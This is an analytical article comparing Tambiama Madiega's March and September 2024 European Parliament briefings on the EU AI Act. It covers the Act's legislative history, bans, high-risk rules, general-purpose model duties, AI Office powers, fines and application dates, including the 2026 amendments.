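# Tambiama Madiega's 2024 European Parliament briefings on the AI Act agreement and its adoption

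## The two 2024 briefings and the lawmaking they record

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Tambiama Madiega, a policy analyst at the European Parliament, followed the legislation in a briefing called *Artificial intelligence act*, which went through four editions. The third (Madiega, March 2024) describes the political deal that negotiators struck in December 2023, and the fourth (Madiega, September 2024) describes the finished law.

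### The author and the series

Madiega works for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), which prepares background papers for the Parliament's members and staff. According to the biography he supplied for the OECD's *Tambiama Andre Madiega* page, he works on digital policy (e-commerce, telecoms and internet regulation, intellectual property) and has a doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence. The reading list at the end of the fourth edition includes other EPRS papers he wrote on regulatory sandboxes, general-purpose AI and the watermarking of AI-generated content, and one on facial recognition that he wrote with a colleague.

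The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) undertakes to analyse every substantial proposal for EU law at each stage of its passage, according to its *About EPRS* page. It does much of this through the series "EU Legislation in Progress", to which Madiega's briefing belongs. Ferguson (2015), *Legislation in progress*, explains that one expert analyst drafts each paper, tracks the proposal, keeps in touch with the committee staff who handle it, and revises the text as the file moves, so each edition describes the situation on its date. The briefings follow a fixed plan, set out on the EPRS page *EU Legislation in Progress*, which covers the purpose and legal aspects of the proposal, what it would change, the background, the views of stakeholders, and the opinions of national parliaments and the EU's two advisory committees. Madiega kept to that plan in both 2024 editions, and some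 of their pitfalls for readers come from it.

Both editions end with the same disclaimer that the document is background material for members and staff, that its author alone is responsible for the content, and that any opinions in it do not represent an official position of the Parliament. The briefings therefore give Madiega's interpretation of the law. He was well placed to interpret it, but only the Regulation is legally binding where its wording differs from his.

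### How the Act became law

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on an identical text. They do most of this work in trilogues, which are closed, informal negotiations between representatives of all three institutions. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, as Del Monte (2025) points out in *Understanding trilogue*, yet the institutions held 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. A successful trilogue produces a provisional political agreement, which has no legal force until the Parliament and the Council formally approve it, as the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure* page also stresses.

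The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its common position in December 2022. In the Parliament, the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees handled the file jointly. Each supplied a rapporteur to steer the file and lead the Parliament's negotiating team. The two rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

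Trilogues opened on 14 June 2023. A list of committee documents from the European Parliament (2024) shows further rounds on 18 July, 2–3 October, 24 October, and 6 and 8 December. Madiega (September 2024) and the Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page in its Legislative Train series, which tracks pending laws, also include September as a trilogue month, but the committee list has no report on a September round. The difference may be due to staff-level talks, which the institutions sometimes also call trilogues.

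The last round of negotiations took more than 37 hours. According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, negotiators met from 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December until 1 p.m. the next day and settled the rules on general-purpose models. They met again at 9 a.m. on Friday to deal with prohibited practices and national security, and reached agreement shortly before midnight. Sources date the agreement differently because it came so late at night. Madiega (March 2024) gives 9 December, while the Parliament's list gives 8 December.

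Agence Europe reported that a series of technical meetings would follow to finalise the last details of the text. A draft leaked on 22 January 2024, and all 27 member states approved the deal in early February, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament committees back draft legislation for AI regulation*. On 2 February the Council's representative committed by letter to approving the Parliament's position, as the European Parliament (2024) notes in its resolution on the Act. The two committees endorsed the agreed text on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions.

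Madiega (March 2024) gives the counts for June 2023 and February 2024, and the Parliament's own records match him on both: the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* entry in its Legislative Observatory for the first, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a press release, for the second. Neither of his editions has the count for the vote that mattered most. On 13 March 2024 the full Parliament backed the Act by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, figures that Radel-Cormann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, recorded for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Compared with June 2023, support had grown and abstentions had nearly halved, though the number of members voting against had risen too. (Anyone checking the date should know that the Legislative Train page puts this vote in March 2023 in one passage and in March 2024 in another. The second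 is right.)

The remaining steps were formal. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published it on 12 July, and it entered into force twenty days later.

### The risk-based approach

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, those that can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, must meet set requirements before they can enter the EU market. For chatbots, deepfakes and similar cases, the Act imposes transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, get no new obligations. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other systems, come under separate rules,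 with extra duties for the most capable. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on these models, which was not in the Commission's proposal. Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) write in *AI Act implementation timeline* that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

### What changed between March and September

The third edition came out just before the plenary vote. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), the blog entry that accompanied it, is dated 11 March 2024, two days before the vote. EPRS first posted this entry in November 2021 and updated it again after the vote. The current version (Madiega, 2021) dates the fourth edition to 2 September 2024. The European Parliament's Think Tank page, *Artificial intelligence act*, also carries the fourth edition.

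| | Third edition (March 2024) | Fourth edition (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the file | Final first-reading vote in plenary still to come | Procedure completed |
| Place of the description of the rules | Under "Legislative process", as the main points of the rules | Under a new heading, "Final text" |
| Negotiations | Date of the deal, no trilogue months | Trilogue months, deal dated only to December 2023 |
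| Vote counts | June 2023 and February 2024 | None |
| Closing dates | None | Parliament, Council, signature, publication, entry into force |
| Highest fine in the 2021 proposal | €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover | No figure |
| Parliament's powers after adoption | No mention | One new sentence |

Apart from these points and some revisions to a closing passage on the policy debate, the two editions are almost identical. The third edition, from March, states that "The final agreement maintains the risk-based approach proposed by the Commission", while the fourth, from September, states that the AI Act adopts a risk-based approach. The third edition also states that national and EU bodies "will be" responsible for implementation, which the fourth changes to the present tense. The definitions, the list of bans, the account of high-risk systems and the rules for GPAI models are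 almost unchanged. Both editions omit the opening bracket before Tudorache's party.

Madiega could turn a description of a provisional agreement into a description of the law by changing the heading and some tenses, because negotiators had already settled the substance in the December deal and in the technical drafting of the following weeks. The committees endorsed the resulting text in February. Members of the Parliament can in principle amend a provisional agreement in plenary, but Del Monte explains that they seldom do because any amendment would send the text back for renegotiation with the Council, and breaking one deal makes the next one harder to get. The Council had already committed to the text by letter, so the plenary vote was effectively a choice between accepting and rejecting it. The third edition therefore gives a fair outline of the Act, even though Madiega wrote it before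 the Act was adopted.

The match does not prove that the text was unchanged in every detail between February and July, because a summary of about four pages is too coarse to reflect changes in the wording of single articles. The fourth edition is also not an independent check on the third. Madiega carried the description forward, so any errors he made in March were probably still there in September.

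The cuts also removed two useful details from the fourth edition: the size of the majorities and the proposal's ceiling on fines. Both editions give €35 million or 7% of turnover as the highest fine in the final law, but only the third shows that lawmakers raised it.

In exchange, the fourth edition adds one sentence about the Parliament's own role. Madiega writes that during implementation the Parliament can revive its cross-party group on AI and digital matters. It can also formally object to harmonised standards (European technical standards; a product that follows them is presumed to comply) and to the secondary rules the Commission adopts under the Act. This was probably the most useful addition for members and staff, the readers he was writing for.

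### Criticism that belongs to the 2021 proposal

Readers of either edition can easily mistake objections to the Commission's 2021 draft for objections to the final law. The series' fixed plan calls for stakeholder and academic views on the proposal, and Madiega kept the views he had gathered on the 2021 draft almost unchanged in both 2024 editions. They appear before the description of the law. In the fourth edition, the objections fill about three pages, and the heading "Final text" does not appear until page 7 of 13.

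The wording of the third and fourth editions makes it easy to mistake criticism of the Commission's draft for criticism of the agreed act. In both, Madiega reports Martin Ebers and colleagues as stressing that "the AI act lacks effective enforcement structures", but their paper dates from October 2021 and discusses the draft. He also reports that commentators regretted "a crucial gap in the AI act", because people affected by AI systems had no right to complain to the supervising authorities. The December 2023 deal gave them that right, so this criticism was out of date before the third edition appeared. Agence Europe noted the change at the time, and the Parliament listed consumers' right to launch complaints among the headline points of *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its press release on the plenary vote.

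Both editions also cite a study by the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank that Madiega describes as representing large online platforms. The study estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Madiega adds that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies and other economists disputed such estimates. The study's figures are for the 2021 draft, which defined AI more broadly and had no chapter on GPAI models, so they are not estimates for the Act that passed.

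Both editions include criticism of the final text in the passage on the policy debate near the end. Madiega cites academics who had read the outcome of the trilogues, such as Philipp Hacker, who welcomed the Act but thought compliance costs would be substantial.

The briefing ended at its fourth edition once the procedure was complete, and other EPRS analysts have written the service's later papers on the Act. Tristan Marcelin and Lucille Killmayer wrote the 2025 timeline, which links to Madiega's briefing. Marcelin then wrote a note on who enforces what, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Maria Niestadt now signs the Legislative Train page. Her briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) covers, at the proposal stage, the amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk rules in July 2026.

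## What the agreement settled: definitions, bans, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

In his 2024 briefings, Madiega lists what the Parliament and the Council agreed, but he seldom says who had asked for what or who gave way. Madiega (October 2023), an entry on the AI Act in the Legislative Train series written during the trilogues, fills much of that gap by setting out the Council's position of December 2022 and the Parliament's of June 2023. Comparing that entry with the final law shows that the Parliament got its definition of AI but lost much of what it wanted on biometrics and policing. Both institutions had wanted a filter for high-risk systems, although Madiega later credited it to the Parliament alone.

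### The definition of an AI system

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that used machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods or statistical methods, and it allowed the Commission to update this list of techniques. The Big Data Value Association, an industry body, objected that the definition would cover even the simplest search and sorting algorithms. The Council dropped statistical methods from the list. The Parliament abandoned the list and adopted the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

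The final text follows the Parliament on the definition of an AI system. Madiega (September 2024) gives the wording, under which an AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, and "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. It "may" adapt after deployment, so a model that stops learning at release still counts. Some early summaries of the deal, such as eucrim's *AI Act*, quote a shorter OECD definition that mentions neither autonomy nor adaptation.

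Madiega adds that the definition is not meant to cover simpler traditional software and that the Commission must write guidelines on it, but he does not explain how to distinguish such software from AI. Recital 12 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI and excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". It lists two families of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council had kept these two in 2022, so the Act uses the Council's list to explain the Parliament's definition.

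Under the recital, a program that a benefits office uses to check income against thresholds written by officials is not AI, but a model trained on past decisions to suggest new ones is. Expert systems are harder to classify. Specialists write down all the rules, which points to exclusion, but a reasoning engine then chains them together to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down, and the recital counts inference from encoded knowledge as AI.

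### What the Act leaves out

The Act explicitly excludes military, defence and national security uses, as the Council wanted. The Parliament wanted research largely exempt, and the Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output.

Madiega's summary makes the military exemption sound slightly broader than it is. He writes that the Act excludes systems placed on the market or used for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of the EU, in its press release on the December deal, limited the military exemption to systems used "exclusively" for military or defence purposes. Image-analysis software that both an army and a police force use therefore falls under the Act because of the police use. The research exemption is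 similarly limited to systems whose sole purpose is research, so it no longer covers a laboratory's prototype once the laboratory starts to sell it.

He also omits an exemption that affects far more people, the one for individuals who use AI for non-professional reasons. It comes partly from the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity.

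### The eight bans

The 2021 proposal banned four practices and the final text bans eight, according to both 2024 editions. The table compares Madiega's list with his description of the proposal.

| Practice | In the 2021 proposal | Main limit or exception in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make harmful decisions | Subliminal techniques only | Significant harm |
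| Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Physical or mental disability | Significant harm |
| Social scoring | By or for public authorities only | Treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement | Yes, with exceptions | Exceptions for certain victims, threats and suspects |
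| Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | No | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | No | None listed |
| Inferring emotions | No | Only in workplaces and educational institutions, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Inferring sensitive traits, such as race or sexual orientation, from biometric data | No | Exception for lawful labelling or filtering in law enforcement |

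The Council had proposed extending the ban on social scoring to private actors. The last four practices in the table were on the Parliament's list in June 2023, but only the ban on scraping remained almost unchanged in the agreement.

The Parliament wanted to ban both real-time and later use of biometric identification, which matches people's faces, voices or gait against a database, except for later searches in cases of severe crime with a judge's prior approval. The final text bans only real-time use by law enforcement and allows it for three purposes: finding certain victims and missing people, preventing certain threats, and identifying suspects in serious crimes. The Commission had proposed nearly the same three purposes in 2021, so the Parliament's proposed ban had little effect on the list, although the Council of the EU reported additional safeguards and a restriction to the most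 serious crimes. Running recorded footage through a face database later is generally classed as high-risk rather than banned.

Madiega describes the threats that justify real-time identification as "substantial and imminent". The Council's press release also mentions "foreseeable" threats, such as terrorist attacks, which need not be imminent. Police can therefore use real-time identification in somewhat more situations than the briefings suggest.

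The Parliament also wanted to ban predictive policing systems, but the compromise bans only those that assess individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits. A program that scores a man's likelihood of committing burglary from his age, address and personality test is banned. If a detective already has verified facts linking him to a burglary and uses the program to support her own assessment, an exception to the ban applies, and Recital 59 of the Act classes the program as high-risk. The Act does not specify how much evidence the detective needs before the program counts as support for her judgement. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that applying the bans requires a case-by-case assessment.

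The agreement also narrowed the Parliament's ban on emotion recognition. Madiega's 2023 entry lists that ban without any limit on where the technology is used, while the final ban applies only at work and in education. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, along with polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities.

The law's ban on manipulation is stricter than Madiega's summary, which describes the banned manipulation as "leading to significant harm". Article 5, in the copy on RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* page, also covers manipulation that is "reasonably likely to cause" such harm, and it applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or the effect. A company cannot avoid the ban by showing that it meant no harm or that nobody has yet been harmed. In 2026, lawmakers also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or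 child sexual abuse material.

### High-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be classed as high-risk through product law or through its use. Under product law, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Madiega gives medical devices as an example but omits the outside-assessment condition. In 2026 lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component". According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, functions that serve only convenience or performance do not count.

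The other route is Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The annex lists particular uses within each of these areas, and a system is classed as high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of those uses.

Madiega mistakenly writes that providers of high-risk systems must in some cases assess the impact on fundamental rights. According to the Council's press release, this task falls to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and Madiega's own 2023 entry described the Parliament's demand the same way. A company that sells software to a public authority and relies on the 2024 briefings would expect to do an assessment that is the authority's job. Neither edition mentions the emergency procedure that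 lets police use a high-risk tool in urgent cases before it has passed its conformity assessment.

#### Who asked for the filter?

The Commission had proposed to automatically treat every listed use as high-risk. According to both 2024 editions, a filter provision was added to the law "at the Parliament's request". Under this provision, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

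Both the Council and the Parliament went into the trilogues wanting a way out of the automatic high-risk classification, so the filter was not the Parliament's idea alone, though the Parliament may have shaped its wording. According to Madiega's earlier Legislative Train entry, the Council's text of December 2022 added "a horizontal layer on top of the high-risk classification" to leave out systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. Six months later, the Parliament adopted its position, which added a requirement of "significant risk". The Council used nearly the same phrase about a horizontal layer when it announced the deal in 2023, and Niestadt repeats both positions in the later version of the entry.

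#### How the filter works

A provider cannot use the filter simply by arguing that its system is harmless. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which Madiega puts in an endnote:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
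- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever condition it meets. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, for example. Suppose an employer with hundreds of CVs in different layouts buys a tool that copies names, degrees and past jobs into a standard table. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The tool does no profiling because it does not evaluate anyone, so its provider can use the filter.

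If the tool also ranks the applicants from best to worst, it evaluates people on their personal data, so under the profiling rule it cannot use the filter to avoid the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, support this result. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, they classify tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. This holds even if a manager makes the final choice, since the draft's section on Annex III states that a provider cannot escape the class merely by requiring human involvement. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) draws the same lesson for employers.

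Splitting the product in two would not avoid the high-risk classification either, because the draft guidelines treat a module that reformats CVs and feeds them to another that ranks the applicants as a single high-risk system with it. A separate reformatting tool keeps its exemption only if it does not structure or supply material that influences individual decisions. It is unclear whether this exempts a tool that does not rank applicants but moves "years of relevant experience" to the top of every CV, since someone has to decide which experience is relevant.

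The provider makes the first judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. Neither edition of the briefing mentions these duties, so both make the filter look more like a complete exemption from the Act than it is. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept all three duties.

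### General-purpose AI models

The Council's 2022 text added provisions for general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning systems that people can use for many purposes. The Parliament went further and wanted all providers of foundation models, as large general-purpose models were then called, to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also wanted strict transparency duties for generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

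The final law splits these demands between two tiers. Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The law therefore keeps a narrower form of the Parliament's broad duty of protection, and only for the top tier.

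Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

Madiega defines GPAI models a little too narrowly, as models trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns from the data without human labels. The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, puts "including where" before this description, so self-supervised training is an example, not a requirement.

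#### What the threshold measures

The law presumes that a model belongs in the top tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In both 2024 editions, Madiega wrongly defines "FLOPs" as floating-point operations "per second", and an endnote adds that they measure a computer's processing speed. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", which is a total. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are almost identical.

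The relation between the two is simple:

total operations = operations per second × training time in seconds

A computing cluster that performs 10^19 operations a second reaches 10^25 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A cluster one-tenth as fast takes about 116 days. Both training runs reach the threshold, and any further computation takes them over it. If the threshold measured speed, as Madiega describes it, a cluster would have to be a million times faster than the first one to reach it, and the top tier would have been practically empty.

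The law does not presume that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, but the Commission can still designate it as doing so if its capabilities or impact match those of models in the top tier. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For example, it might designate a model that used 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold, if thousands of businesses had built it into their products. Madiega reports this power correctly in an endnote and lists some of the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes. Whether lawmakers set it at the right level was already disputed in 2024.

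#### The late resistance

The briefings mention "protracted negotiations" but not the governments' opposition to the rules for the most powerful models. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, France and Germany were among several member states that pressed for looser requirements in the weeks after the December deal to protect their national champions. Italy and Austria also had concerns about the agreement, and Austria's included data protection.

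Germany dropped its opposition on 30 January 2024, after the liberal FDP, a party in its governing coalition, did the same. France followed after obtaining regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. A source told Agence Europe that the text had changed little at the last minute and that an accompanying declaration had met some governments' wishes. France therefore seems to have won assurances about how the Commission would apply the rules, but little change to the rules themselves.

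#### What a code of practice does

The Act states the duties of general-purpose AI providers in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Providers that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, or set common rules instead if the code proves inadequate.

Madiega distinguishes using a code of practice to show compliance from the presumption of conformity that a provider gains by following a harmonised standard. He discusses both under the heading "Codes of practice and presumption of conformity", but does not say that following a code gives a provider that presumption. A provider of a systemic-risk model may legally stay outside an approved code, but it must then show by other adequate means that it meets its duties.

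## The AI Office, fines and the dates on which the rules apply

Both 2024 editions deal with enforcement, fines and dates in two paragraphs and a few endnotes. Madiega's dates were right when he wrote them, but lawmakers have since moved the later ones. His account of the AI Office leaves out most of its powers. He gives only one figure for fines and misstates which breaches it covers.

### The AI Office

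The Parliament entered the trilogues wanting a new EU body to help enforce the Act. The Commission instead set up the AI Office within its own administration. Its decision dates from January 2024 and took effect in February, before the Parliament voted on the final text. Madiega (September 2024) gives both dates in an endnote. In the main text, he writes that the office is meant "to provide advice on the implementation of the new rules", particularly those for GPAI models, and to develop codes of practice.

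The Office is also a regulator. Under Article 88 of the Act, the Commission alone supervises the providers of GPAI models, and it does so through the Office. Articles 89 to 93 and Article 101 set out its powers, and a case could go through these steps:

1. The Office monitors providers. A company that builds on a model can complain about the model's provider, and the Act's scientific panel can warn the Office of a systemic risk.
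2. The Office asks the provider for documents and information.
3. If the answers are not enough, the Office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. The Commission can order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept binding commitments from the provider.
5. The Commission can fine the provider.

The Commission settled the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which allows evaluators to demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers set during training), and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, presumably so that the company cannot see the tests and prepare the model for them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the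 provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

The briefings describe the AI Office as giving advice, so readers who relied on them would not have expected it to have enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Madiega's wording may reflect the Office's early work, since these powers did not start until August 2026.

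*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment, and providers can rely on codes it finds adequate.

### The other authorities and the Office's wider role since 2026

Madiega names the other enforcement bodies but says little about what they do. Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems. The AI Board is made up of member state representatives and helps coordinate national authorities. An advisory forum gives the views of industry, civil society and academia, and the scientific panel consists of independent experts.

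In 2024 the Commission was responsible for GPAI models, and national authorities for most AI systems built on them. The Omnibus has since given the AI Office exclusive responsibility for a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the GPAI model behind it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed this only where a single provider developed both, and the extension to corporate groups matches the Council's position. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

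The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a Spanish start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, the Spanish authorities supervise the chatbot, while the Office still supervises the model. The Spanish authorities also supervise a Spanish hotel chain that uses OpenAI's chatbot, because the Office is responsible for deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

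There are exceptions for systems built on a company's own model. National authorities keep those related to products under EU safety laws, those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. (Cuatrecasas lists biometric systems among the exceptions, but the point of Annex III that the Omnibus cites covers critical infrastructure.)

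The Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National authorities that suspect a breach can ask the Office to step in, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

### Fines

Both briefings mention "heavy fines" and give one figure in an endnote. Madiega writes that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices "or non-compliance related to requirements on data". The part about data is wrong, because Article 99(3), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page, sets this maximum only for the practices that Article 5 prohibits.

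The mistake probably comes from the 2021 proposal, which put breaches of its data requirements in the highest tier of fines, alongside breaches of the bans. In the final law, the data requirements are part of the general duties of providers of high-risk systems, and breaches of those duties fall in the next tier down, with a maximum of €15 million or 3%. A company that trained a recruitment tool on poor data would therefore risk less than half the fine given in Madiega's endnote.

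*Article 99* lists the other obligations in the middle tier, including the duties of importers, distributors and deployers and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The lowest tier, for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, has a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The European Parliament's announcement of the December 2023 deal gave 1.5%, so the percentage fell between the political agreement and the final text. Madiega's summary was too short to show this kind of detail.

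The Commission can itself impose a separate fine on GPAI providers under Article 101. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to supply requested information.

The table shows the maximum fines for two large companies, one with a turnover of €100 million and one with €2 billion.

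| Breach | Maximum under the Act | Turnover of €100 million | Turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €140 million |
| Other listed duties | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €20 million |
| Breach by a GPAI provider (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €60 million |

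For the smaller company, 7% of turnover is €7 million, so the fixed amount applies, and the maximum fine is 35% of a year's turnover. For the larger company, the percentage applies. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount above a turnover of €500 million in every row except misleading information, where the threshold is €750 million. These are maximums, and actual fines must be proportionate.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts applies rather than the higher, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €1.4 million for a prohibited practice. This rule covers only the fines in Article 99, so a small GPAI provider cannot rely on it against a fine under Article 101.

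In 2026 lawmakers extended part of this relief to small mid-caps, companies that are too large to count as medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees. Their fines are capped at the lower amount in the middle and lowest tiers, but not for prohibited practices. If the company with €100 million in turnover had 500 employees, its maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties would be €3 million instead of €15 million, but it could still be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

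The AI Office can itself impose the Article 99 fines on companies whose AI systems it supervises. It can also impose periodic penalty payments for each day a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

### From months to calendar dates

Madiega gives the starting dates in months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets each date on the second day of a month. The table lists the Act's dates, including several he left out.

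| Rules | Interval in the briefings | Date in the 2024 Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 6 months | 2 February 2025 | Applied on time; new bans followed on 2 December 2026 |
| GPAI code of practice ready | 9 months | 2 May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| GPAI duties | 12 months | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time |
| Penalties, except GPAI fines | 12 months | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time |
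| GPAI fines | Not listed separately | 2 August 2026 | Applied on time |
| Transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | None | 2 August 2026 | Applied on time, with extra time to mark content from older systems |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 24 months | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | None | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 August 2027 |
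| High-risk systems under product law | 36 months | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 | None | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

Madiega writes that "the provisions concerning GPAI and penalties" apply after 12 months, in August 2025. He doesn't mention that Article 101, which lets the Commission fine GPAI providers, applied only from August 2026, a year after the duties it enforces. The EPRS timeline by Marcelin and Killmayer includes this exception. The bans applied from February 2025, but the Act's penalties for breaching them applied only from August 2025.

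Companies also get more time for older models. A company that released a model in June 2025 has until August 2027 to meet the GPAI duties for it. If the company released another in September 2025, it had to meet the duties for that model from the start, although the Commission could not fine it until August 2026.

The briefings also omit the rule for high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements start to apply. Such a system has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a system if the provider sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date. If in November 2027 a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants, it can keep selling the same design after the rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in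 January 2028 must meet all the requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

Most of the duties covered by the middle tier of fines concern high-risk systems, and these duties have been postponed until December 2027. Until then, authorities will mainly be able to use this tier to enforce the transparency rules.

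### How lawmakers moved the dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Companies would not have known the date in advance. The Parliament and the Council rejected this plan and chose fixed dates.

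The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 and that the Council's representative promised in a letter of 13 May to accept the Parliament's position. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, compared with 49 abstentions on the original Act in March 2024.

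The Council approved the regulation on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

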